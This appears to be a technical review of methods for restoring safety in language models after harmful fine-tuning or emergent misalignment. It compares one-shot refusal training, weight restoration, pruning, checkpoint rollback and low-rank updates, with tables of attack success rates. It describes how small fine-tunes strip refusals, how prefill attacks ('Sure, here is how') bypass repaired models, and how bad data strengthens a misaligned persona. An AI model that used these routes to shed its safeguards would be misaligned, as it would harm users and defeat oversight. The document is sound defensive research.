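KL(π₀ ‖ πₛ) on harmful prompts + KL(π* ‖ πₛ) on task prompts

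Here π₀ is the original safe model, π* is the damaged model, and πₛ is the damaged model after training on s. The first term rewards answering harmful requests as the original model did, and the second rewards keeping what the user's fine-tuning taught. From 256 candidates, the method selected a short refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. Training made ten passes over this example and took a minute or two.

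The experiments covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the GPT-4.1 repair used ten. After harmful fine-tuning, GPT-4.1's attack success rate was 96.4%, and the repair lowered it to 0%.

The paper attributes the result to the low rank of the safety gradient. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered by size. For the gradient of a refusal, the 20 largest pieces accounted for 86% to 95% of the total squared size, depending on the model. The main gradient directions for a single general refusal also overlapped heavily with those for the whole candidate set, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. If most refusals push the weights in the same few directions, one of them can substitute for the rest. Moving the weights along only the top 20 directions was enough to restore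 safety.

Any short example has a low-rank gradient, whatever its topic, because each token adds at most one rank-1 term to the gradient of a weight matrix. Low rank is therefore not specific to safety, and a fair test would compare the gradients of refusals with those of ordinary answers of the same length.

The results also suggest that the topic of a refusal matters more than this explanation implies. Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on a single refusal of a general request, such as how to cause damage, cut its attack success rate from 95.2% to 0.3% or less. A refusal about illegal activity cut the rate to 0.6%, but one about malware cut it only to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%.

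*Safety at One Shot* also proves that the number of steps needed depends on the effective rank of the loss's curvature and not on the number of weights. The proof assumes that

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L*)

where L is the training loss, L* is its lowest possible value and μ is a positive constant. Under this condition, the gradient can be zero only where the loss is lowest. Training therefore cannot get stuck as it did at x = 1 in the cubic example, but only because the assumption rules that out. L is also the loss on the safety example, which can reach its minimum while the model still answers other harmful requests.

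### How far "fully recovered" holds

The abstract of *Safety at One Shot* describes safety as "fully recovered". For the Llama models and GPT-4.1, the attack success rate fell to zero or very close to it. For Mistral and Qwen, "recovered" means that the rate returned to roughly its original level. Mistral began at 23.6%, rose to 98.5% after training on 100 harmful examples, and ended at 16.4%. Qwen began at 12.1% and ended at 10.0%. Mistral would still exceed a 5% limit by 11.4 percentage points, and Qwen by 5.

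*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the one-shot method on Llama 3.1 8B and a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.5 9B, after harmful fine-tuning that updated every weight. It used StrongREJECT to evaluate the results, whereas *Safety at One Shot* had used HEx-PHI for its attack success rates.

| Model | Harmful training examples | Test | Unsafe before repair | Unsafe after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
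| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | HEx-PHI | 95.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | HEx-PHI | 99.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | StrongREJECT | 82% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | StrongREJECT | 90% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | StrongREJECT | 89% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | StrongREJECT | 97% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 500 | StrongREJECT | 95% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1,000 | StrongREJECT | 98% | 98% |

On Llama, the repair fully restored safety after one kind of harmful fine-tuning but barely helped after another. The choice of test prompts cannot fully explain this difference, because the repaired model scored perfectly on the same test after the 100-example attack. The number of harmful examples may not explain it either, because the three harmful datasets also came from different sources. Longer harmful fine-tuning made the repair less effective in at least one case. When the number of passes over the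 100 harmful examples rose from 5 to 30, the share of safe answers from the repaired Qwen model fell from 36% to 23%. *Safety at One Shot* had reported that recovery did not depend on the scale of the harmful fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune this one, so their results may understate how well it works. More steps or a higher learning rate might have repaired the models that failed. Still, a developer can't assume that a recipe that works on one damaged model will work on another, even when both started as the same Llama model.

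Testing a repaired model with plain requests can also miss a remaining weakness. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is how", and the model continues from there. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that these attacks work because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The paper attributes this to weaker gradients at later positions.

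Researchers weakened three chat models by fine-tuning them on Dolly, which raised the rate of harmful responses to between 21% and 26%. They then repaired the models with a method that penalizes tokens the original base model prefers more strongly than the safe model does. The rate on plain requests fell to 1% or less. But prefill attacks, which force the opening of a response, still succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 47.4% before any fine-tuning. The repair restored the original model's safety, including its weakness to these attacks.

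### Choosing the safety data

The wording of the refusal seems to matter little. *Safety at One Shot* tried seven examples from different datasets and models, and the final rate for Mistral varied only from 14.1% to 19.6%. The source of the larger datasets mattered more in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, where preference data from Safe RLHF repaired models better than an older Anthropic dataset. The paper attributes this to the Safe RLHF data's larger size and broader coverage of harm categories. After repair, the pattern of remaining failures across categories depended mainly on the repair data and was similar whatever method had caused the damage.

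A developer who sets a separate limit for each category therefore has a reason to use more than one example. A general refusal example may be enough to bring refusals back, but the developer can then add examples from any categories still over their limits. Adding many examples at once can make the model worse at the user's task. In *Safety at One Shot*, safety examples after the first improved safety very little, while performance on the user's task dropped noticeably.

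Safety data can also make a model less safe. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, most attempts to misalign Gemma 2 failed, and some attempts to repair the resulting models, which were still safe, raised their unsafety scores. The same sometimes happened to Llama models after the two mildest kinds of damage. A developer should therefore measure a model's safety violations before trying to repair it, and skip the repair if there are none.

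### Repairing emergent misalignment

Repairing emergent misalignment requires a different kind of data because the bad behaviour appears in answers to innocent questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) describe experiments at OpenAI in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

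The researchers then trained the model on secure code, with four examples per step. After 35 steps, which makes 140 examples although the paper reports 120, the misalignment score was 0.1%, due to a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another domain mainly suppresses the broad misbehaviour, while data from the original domain does more to reverse the training that caused it. If a developer knows which dataset corrupted the model, a corrected version of that dataset is probably the best data to try first.

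Their explanation for the quick repair resembles the routing account. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one feature that was more active in every misaligned model they examined. They call it the "toxic persona" because it responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misbehaviour. Bad training data may therefore strengthen a character the model learned in pretraining, and a short repair may only have to weaken it again.

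Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of misalignment and warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds. Even for this type, some misbehaviours in a wider set had not returned to their original rates after 180 steps, though all had become less frequent.

Fine-tuning on secure code or health advice to repair emergent misalignment could also weaken a model's refusals. Both kinds of data are harmless answers to ordinary requests, and Guo and colleagues removed refusals by training on such answers. A developer who uses this repair therefore needs to test for both misalignment and lost refusals after each update.

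Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how much the fast repairs prove. They trained Qwen2.5 14B in alternating rounds on risky and safe financial advice, with both kinds of answer to the same questions. They then tested it by collecting 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. At first, the repair looked even faster than OpenAI's. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

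Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. They conclude that length explained most of the apparent rapid realignment. Their length-matched model still realigned, though, so matching the lengths most clearly changed how long the repair lasted. The model may have learned from the original data to write long, careful answers, a habit the shorter risky examples did not undo.

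This evidence comes from one model and one main dataset, and it does not show that length explains OpenAI's results. But matching the lengths of good and bad answers takes little effort, and without it a developer could mistake a change in style for a change in safety.

### Why restored safety is easy to lose

If a few examples can shift a model's late layers back toward refusal, a few others can undo the change. Feasibility describes only a single setting of the weights, so a short fine-tune can turn a model with c(θ) = 0 into one that answers most harmful requests, as the Llama and Qwen models did after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

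Guo and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a ten-example repair to last, although the team did not damage its repaired models a second time. Even 10,000 safety examples did not stop 100 harmless ones from raising Llama's attack success rate to 59.6%.

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* took Llama 3.1 8B through five rounds of harmful training and repair with ORPO. Each repair was still effective, but the unsafety score after repair gradually rose over the rounds. Harmful training also became less effective, and the model's general abilities declined modestly. So a developer can repair a model more than once, but it may not return to exactly the same state each time.

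Safety declined much less when Guo and colleagues used LoRA for the later fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples. The attack success rate rose to 11.0% for the Llama model trained with 10,000 extra safety examples and to 2.5% for the equivalent Qwen model. With 5,000 safety examples, the rates were 31.2% and 16.7%.

A company that controls all fine-tuning of its model can require LoRA, rerun the safety tests after every job and repeat the repair when needed. It can't control how people fine-tune weights they have downloaded. A repair to those weights protects only users who don't fine-tune them further, because fine-tuning on a hundred ordinary instructions can accidentally undo it.

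### Models these experiments leave out

Both explanations for why a little fine-tuning can restore safety assume that the model already contains most of what it needs to behave safely. This is doubtful for a model that never had safety training. The selection method in *Safety at One Shot* also needs a safe original model, π₀, for comparison.

The closest evidence comes from Mistral, which originally had relatively little safety training. Fine-tuning on one example brought its rate of unsafe answers down to somewhat below the original rate, but no further, which suggests that a small repair mostly restores the model's earlier level of safety. Wang and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o without safety training that sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users, and fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made this worse. They did not try to repair it with refusals.

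The evidence on large models is limited but mostly encouraging. *Safety at One Shot* repaired Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and training converged within ten passes at every size. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also responded to small amounts of data. But these models are much less capable than the best current ones. Outside researchers could also use GPT-4.1 only through OpenAI's service, so they could not inspect its weights or limit the size of each training step. Guo and colleagues looked for their routing mechanism only in models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

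There is some evidence that fine-tuning can repair models aligned by reinforcement learning, since Meta used RLHF to align Llama 2 Chat and one example repaired it. Guo and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and warn that other methods may build safety into the weights differently. There is even less evidence about repairing damage caused by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for bad advice, but their repair experiments used only the GPT-4o model damaged by supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that a few dozen correct answers would also repair a model that learned its bad behaviour through rewards.

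## Moving weights back toward a safe version

A developer who still has the model from before its safety declined may not need to teach it to refuse again. If fine-tuning changed the safe weights θ_safe by an amount δ, the developer can undo part of that change:

θ = θ_safe + m ⊙ δ

Here m contains a 0 or a 1 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Setting every entry of m to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting every entry to 0 gives the old model, which lacks the new skill. Restoration starts with all ones and looks for a small set of entries to switch to 0.

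If the old model met the limits, the developer knows one feasible setting of the weights. The search can't get permanently stuck at an infeasible point, because the developer can keep undoing changes until the old model is restored. It is unclear whether some model in between is safe and still has the new skill.

### Restoring selected weights, with rollback

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) present the most thoroughly tested method of this kind in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*. They first measure what they call the harmful direction. They run 256 harmful prompts through a model, record its internal vector at the last token of each prompt from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, and average the vectors. They then try to make the damaged model's average point in the same direction as the safe model's.

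To check that the average internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts affect refusals, researchers shifted the vectors of safe models away from the average for harmful prompts and toward the average for harmless ones. Llama 2 7B, which had refused every harmful question in the test, then answered 72.6% of them.

Each round of restoration has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the two models' harmful directions, which is 1 when they point the same way.
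2. Compute the gradient of this similarity for every weight up to the chosen layer.
3. Keep only the weights that a gradient step would move toward their old values.
4. Among those, take the 0.2% with the largest gradients and copy in their old values.

The method uses gradients to choose which weights to restore, then returns each one exactly to its old value. Each round also caps the number of weights that change, so the size of each step is bounded. Twenty rounds can restore at most 4% of the weights.

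Ordinary gradient descent on all the weights, with a penalty on large changes, worked less well than copying. On one Llama 2 13B model, the harmful rate was still 13% after 60 rounds, whereas copying brought it down to 6.7%. On a Llama 2 7B model trained to detect toxic text, ordinary gradient descent lowered the task score from 65.5 to 48.0 within ten rounds, while copying lowered it only to 62.3.

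The method uses rollback to protect the skill learned in fine-tuning. It first runs five trial rounds. If task performance falls by less than 5%, it continues for up to 15 more rounds, but if the drop passes 5%, it stops and goes back to the model from the previous round. If performance falls too much during the trial, the method starts again and adds a correction to every round. The correction measures the average vector for 256 harmless prompts from the fine-tuning data, then uses the same gradient test to choose a fifth of the newly restored weights and reset them to their fine-tuned values.

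Yang and colleagues tested the method on 125 models, which they made by fine-tuning five chat models on five tasks, such as writing database queries and summarizing conversations, with five different amounts of harmful data mixed in. On average, restoration lowered the harmful rate from 33.25% to 1.74% and reduced task performance by 2.93%. In 15 cases, performance fell by more than 4.5%, close to the cutoff.

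Only nine of the 125 models needed the rollback correction. Their loss of task performance had often exceeded 3%, and rollback reduced it to about 2.5% or less. Most of the protection therefore came from restoring few weights and stopping in time. Rollback also requires a test of the new skill, and a company that fine-tunes models for customers may not have one.

The 1.74% average comes from BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, and includes some failures. One restored Mistral model, trained on toxicity detection with 1,500 harmful examples, answered 14.6% of the BeaverTails questions unsafely and 47.3% of those in HEx-PHI. The original Mistral model's rates were 11.7% and 35.5%, so it would not have met a 5% limit either.

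Some restored models were safer than the originals, which is surprising because the method only copies old weights. Yang and colleagues found that restoration had also moved the average vector for harmless prompts closer to the harmful direction. In Gemma 2B, the cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.81 to 0.97. They count this as better alignment, but it could also make the model refuse more harmless requests. Developers using this method should therefore check for this with a test such as XSTest, as well as running the task benchmark.

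The results also complicate the routing account in the previous section, which places the damage in the late layers. This method never changes the last third of the layers, yet it brought most models close to their original safety. Both findings may be right, since Guo and colleagues studied different models and harmless training data, but a developer shouldn't assume that only the last layers need repair.

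### Choosing weights by their effect on safety

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately unsafe model to choose weights. Its method is called IRR, for "identify, remove and recalibrate". The researchers first fine-tune a copy of the safe model on 1,000 harmful questions and answers. They then subtract the unsafe copy's weights from the safe model's to get a "safety vector", the direction each weight would have to move to make the unsafe copy safe.

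If the user's fine-tuning moved a weight in the opposite direction, IRR marks that change as a candidate for removal. It then estimates how much each weight matters for refusing, using the average squared gradient of the log probability of safe refusals. It resets the candidates that matter most and keeps the rest of the fine-tuning.

Removing a change can damage the new skill, so IRR adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Suppose the model is at a minimum of its task loss, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. If weight i has to move back by δᵢ, the adjustment that raises the loss least is:

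Δ = −(δᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × (column i of H⁻¹)

For example, suppose H for two weights has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5s off it. Moving only the first weight back by 1 raises the loss by 0.5. If the second weight also moves by 0.5 in the opposite direction, as the formula prescribes, the loss rises by only 0.375. The second weight can compensate for the first because their effects on the loss partly overlap.

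Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on programming examples, which raised its unsafe rate on HEx-PHI to 37.6%. IRR reduced the rate to 2.1%, while the score on HumanEval, a programming test, stayed at 19.0%. RESTA, an older method that adds the safety vector to every weight, reached a similar unsafe rate of 3.0% but lowered the programming score to 14.9%, which supports selecting which weights to change.

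IRR reduced the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 72.6% to 18.9%, close to the original chat model's 17.0%. Moving a model's weights back toward an older version also brings back most of that version's weaknesses.

NLSR (neuron-level safety realignment) copies whole neurons into the damaged model. It first builds a reference model by amplifying the safe model's safety features, and then identifies the neurons that matter most for safety. If fine-tuning has changed any of these neurons substantially, NLSR replaces them with the reference model's versions. This needs no further training, but each neuron includes many weights, so replacing it may also overwrite some that the new skill depends on.

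### Changing weights without copying old ones

The pruning step in *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) needs no earlier safe model. It runs harmful examples through the damaged model and scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives. It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 20% of those it considers. The step takes two or three minutes.

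Moving the weights back had a modest benefit. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on a sentiment task with 20% harmful data, it lowered the harmful rate from 79.4% to 64.6% and accuracy from 95.2% to 93.4%. On mathematics, the harmful rate fell from 77.8% to 65.3%, but accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.1%.

It is also doubtful that Antidote finds weights specific to harmful behaviour. When Huang and colleagues chose the weights using harmless examples instead, the average harmful rate was 68.5%, compared with 67.4% using harmful ones. Most of the effect may come from disrupting the model in general.

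In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to every weight of a damaged model, and its rate of harmful answers fell. More noise lowered the rate further but also reduced accuracy on mathematics, which fell to 0.7% at the highest setting. At that setting, the model probably gives few harmful answers because it gives few usable answers of any kind. A falling attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of restored safety without a capability test.

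Panacea replaces the random noise with a calculated change:

ε = ρ ∇h / ‖∇h‖

Here h is the model's loss on harmful answers, and ρ is the largest change allowed. The change ε is a single step in the direction that most quickly makes harmful answers less probable. The method computes ε repeatedly during fine-tuning and trains the other weights so that the model learns the task and ε works well when added at the end. A developer who has only the finished, damaged model would have to repeat the fine-tuning to use this method.

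On Llama 2 7B with 10% harmful data, the fine-tuned model's harmful rate fell from 44.3% before the final step to 20.1% after it. Accuracy on mathematics rose slightly, from 16.0% to 16.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that ε made its largest changes in the early layers of Llama 2 but in the last layers of Qwen2, which is another reason not to assume that every model needs repair in the same place.

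The curvature-aware method of Bach and colleagues also moves away from harmful answers, but it takes the user's task into account. Its step is:

Δ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

L_harm is the loss on harmful text, and H describes how the loss on ordinary task examples curves, so H⁻¹ plays the same role as in the weighted direction from the section on nonlinear optimization. To keep the computation manageable, the method changes only the LoRA weights and estimates H⁻¹ from a series of gradients. It copies nothing from the old model. Bach and colleagues argue that the method works because the loss on harmful text keeps much the same shape after fine-tuning.

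After fine-tuning on Dolly, Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful responses to 24.7% of the prompts from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The method reduced this to 1.5%, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 60.2% to 75.1%, close to the original model's 76.4%. The loss on Dolly, which measures the new skill, rose from 1.2 to 1.4, more than the 0.1 increase the method allows on its own task examples.

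The repair was weaker against prefill attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, these attacks succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model. The repaired Qwen model stayed safe under larger random changes to its weights than the unrepaired one did. This does not show that the repair would survive further fine-tuning, because fine-tuning does not change weights at random.

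### Comparing the results

All of these teams except NLSR's and Antidote's report results for Llama 2 7B Chat, and Wang and colleagues tested Antidote on that model. The table shows one fine-tuned version of the model from each set of experiments.

| Method | Fine-tuning task | Harmful data added | Safety test | Unsafe before → after | Task result before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight restoration (Yang and colleagues) | Detecting AI-edited text | 1,500 examples | BeaverTails | 56.4% → 0.1% | 94.3 → 90.3 |
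| IRR | Mathematics | None | HEx-PHI | 28.5% → 0.6% | 43.1% → 42.9% |
| Antidote | Mathematics | 10% | BeaverTails | 47.2% → 37.3% | 20.0% → 20.4% |
| Panacea | Mathematics | 10% | BeaverTails | 47.2% → 35.7% | 20.0% → 17.2% |
| Curvature-aware restoration | Everyday instructions (Dolly) | None | AdvBench | 21.4% → 0% | Loss 1.1 → 1.3 |

Only the rows for Antidote and Panacea are directly comparable. The others differ in training data, safety test and judge, and these differences can affect the results more than the method does. For instance, the Panacea repair of Llama 2 7B left a harmful rate of 20.1% on BeaverTails but 1.5% on AdvBench, so the 0% in the last row may partly reflect an easier test.

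Even in a direct comparison, the gap between Panacea and Antidote depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found a much larger gap on Gemma 2 9B, where Panacea lowered the harmful rate from 54.4% to 15.6% and Antidote lowered it only to 31.0%. Panacea also raised accuracy on mathematics from 77.0% to 80.3%, while Antidote left it almost unchanged.

Weight restoration and IRR both copy weights from an old safe model, and their large reductions suggest that such a model is valuable. But no experiment here compares them with Panacea or the curvature-aware method on the same damaged model.

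### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the model becomes unsafe, they can go back through the checkpoints one at a time until the violation disappears. This works only if the model learned its new skill before it became unsafe.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) looked for such a gap in emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and saved checkpoints about every five steps. At each checkpoint, they asked the model to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored the answers, and the researchers compared them with answers from the same model trained on secure code.

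Seven training runs, from five of the models, ended in misalignment. In five of these runs, the last safe checkpoint had at least 90% of the final model's progress on the task. The other two had 75% and 87%, and the average across all seven was 93%. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had made 93% of its progress by step 8 of 40, before any detectable misalignment. The task was writing insecure code, so it is only a stand-in for a skill that a developer would want.

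In these results, a checkpoint counted as safe if its scores were not significantly worse than those of the model trained on secure code. This is a weak standard because it could miss small differences and sets no absolute limit on bad behaviour. The researchers also searched backwards from the end of training and took the first checkpoint that passed, which makes it more likely that the chosen checkpoint passed by luck. Under adversarial prompts, an early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained model.

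Going back to an earlier checkpoint worked much less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after making 39% of their progress on the task, and no safe checkpoint kept 90% of that progress. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between the task and the test, since bad medical advice is itself a way of harming people. Truthfulness sometimes declined early even with the code data. In one run of Llama 3.1 70B, the last checkpoint without a significant decline in truthfulness had made no progress on the task.

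Going back to an earlier checkpoint may work less well for lost refusals than for emergent misalignment, because a model may lose its refusals before it has learned much else. A hundred harmless examples were enough to remove most refusals from the models that Guo and colleagues studied. A developer can check for this with little effort by testing the saved checkpoints. If the last safe one has most of the skill, it may be a better starting point for further repair than the final model.

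### Leaving the weights alone

*HyperSafe* instead protects the new skill by leaving the weights that carry it unchanged. It adds the small network described in the first section, which intercepts harmful prompts. To fit this network to a fine-tuned model, the method runs 50 prompts from the user's task through the model and averages the model's internal vectors at each layer. A second network, trained beforehand, turns these averages into the small network's weights.

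Fitting a safety network to a new model takes a single pass through the second network. But in these experiments, training that second network required 18 other fine-tuned versions of the same base model, each with its own safety network.

The same experiments show that changing the weights can make a model less accurate at its task. The researchers repaired 12 fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models with the one-example method from the previous section. The average harmful rate on BeaverTails fell from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average task accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 54.0%. On one set of science questions, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. HyperSafe reduced the harmful rate to 0.1% and kept accuracy at 68.5%.

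HyperSafe is poorly suited to emergent misalignment because it classifies only the prompt. The small network would label an innocent remark such as "I am bored" as safe, and the damaged model would then answer.

### When there is no useful way back

Some unsafe models, such as base models that never had safety training, have no safe earlier version to return to. A model with only partial safety training, such as the original Mistral, can provide a starting point, but not one known to be safe. Antidote and the curvature-aware method can still run in these cases, but Bach and colleagues' explanation of their results assumes that the model was once safe. The developer may have to train on safety examples instead.

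An ancestor also helps little when the same weights carry both the damage and the new skill. Yang and colleagues had more difficulty with classification than with tasks such as summarizing. They explain that classification accuracy is more sensitive to weight changes, so the 5% cutoff ends restoration sooner. Bach and colleagues expect similar trouble when safety and the task overlap, as in creative writing. In the medical experiments, the skill was giving bad advice, so removing the harm would have removed much of what the model had learned.

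Moving weights back may not remove a planted trigger. If someone corrupted the pretraining data, the ancestor may contain the trigger too. If the trigger came from later fine-tuning, returning every weight to its old value would remove it. Restoring only 4% of them might not, because the method chooses those weights using ordinary harmful prompts, and a model with a planted trigger may already refuse all of them.

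## Limiting the loss of capabilities

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are a hard test of whether a repair can protect capabilities, because many start out unsafe and they have a lot of ability to lose. Latif and colleagues ran the same Qwen3 weights with thinking off and then on. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The rise from 18.3% to 20.0% for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, could be due to chance.

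Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the capability a model loses through safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, or zero if performance did not fall. In the notation used here, the tax is the rise in f, and the capability floor limits it to F − f(θ₀).

### Short refusals and long ones

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) coined the term in *Safety Tax*. They took three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each (s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B), all built from the same Qwen chat model. They fine-tuned every weight on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, making five passes over the data.

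The two datasets tried were DirectRefusal and SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, the model's thought is always "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the thoughts are long and vary by request, covering why someone might be asking and what harm an answer could do.

The table gives the results for s1.1-32B. The harmful answers come from testing the model on 1,000 BeaverTails questions. AIME 2024 and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

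| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

Only DirectRefusal would meet a 5% limit on harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three benchmarks than the chat model had been before reasoning training. SafeChain preserved most of the model's reasoning ability but left the rate of harmful answers far above the limit. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain reduced GPQA accuracy by 8 points and raised the rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 30.5%.

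The form of the data probably explains why direct refusals restored more safety but reduced accuracy more. Nearly every token in a DirectRefusal example is about refusing, and the thought is always the same, so the model learns one response thoroughly. It also learns to stop thinking after six words, and the dataset has no harmless requests from which it could learn when to keep thinking.

In a SafeChain example, hundreds of tokens go to reasoning and only a few to the decision to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning weights every token equally, so that decision makes up only a small part of the training signal. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found evidence that this matters. They compared a small Qwen3 model's token probabilities on harmful requests with those of a copy instructed to be safe. The probabilities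 differed most in the first ten tokens of the response and much less after the thirtieth.

### Training on the model's own words

SafeChain cost DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only one point on GPQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain thoughts, so they resembled what the smaller one would have written anyway. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, turned this idea into a method. Before fine-tuning, the model that needs repair rewrites the safety data:

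1. The developer shows the model the reasoning from one example and asks for it in the model's own words, then does the same with the answer.
2. A filter rejects any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, and puts the original text back.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the result.

On s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, plain DirectRefusal raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 99.5% but cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten data, 96.3% of responses were safe and accuracy was 48.7%. Rewriting therefore reduced the loss of accuracy from 39.3 points to 9.1. On s1.1-32B, it reduced the loss from 21.4 points to 8.3. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, a dataset of longer, policy-based reasoning, where accuracy rose only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

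Xie and colleagues attribute the loss of capabilities to how much the safety data differs from the model's usual output. In one experiment, they kept the dataset at 600 examples and had a model rewrite a growing share of them. Accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. This fits their explanation, but a model asked to restate a six-word thought will probably write a longer one, so some of the benefit could come from teaching the model to keep thinking.

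Fu and colleagues train the model on its own answers instead of fixed examples. A frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. It receives the same request as the model, plus an instruction to refuse if the request is harmful and help if it is harmless. Training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the model's at every token of the model's answer. Where the probabilities already match, training changes little, so most of the change falls on the opening words of harmful answers.

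| Model | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% → 15.4% | 51.7% → 48.0% | 1.7% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% → 3.9% | 71.4% → 72.0% | 0.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0% → 86.6% | 0.8% → 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% → 32.3% | 61.2% → 60.9% | 0.7% → 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 73.0% → 71.8% | 0.3% → 4.1% |

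Qwen3-8B's gain comes entirely from two coding benchmarks. Its scores on the three mathematics and science benchmarks fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Its score on HumanEval, one of the coding benchmarks, rose from 82.9% to 93.3%, but SafeChain training also raised that score, to 92.7%, while making the model less safe. Part of the gain may therefore come from tidier output and have little to do with how the method teaches safety.

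### Low-rank updates

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) keeps the DirectRefusal data and restricts the update instead. At rank 1, LoRA adds a matrix baᵀ to a layer's weights, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, this changes the layer's output by b(aᵀx), so the change is always along b and is proportional to aᵀx. If aᵀx is large for harmful requests and small for mathematics problems, the update changes the refusals and has little effect on mathematics.

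Full fine-tuning has no such restriction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of its weight changes, which is the total squared size of a change divided by the squared size of its largest rank-1 component. The stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers, so training on one simple behavior had changed the weights in dozens of directions.

In tests on reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming close to the original. The 14-billion model lost a little accuracy on programming and the 8-billion model on AIME, a mathematics test, while the 7-billion model improved slightly. Rank-1 LoRA worked as well as higher ranks or better. In the largest model, training 16 of the 48 layers gave a better balance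 between safety and accuracy when those layers were in the middle than when they were early or late.

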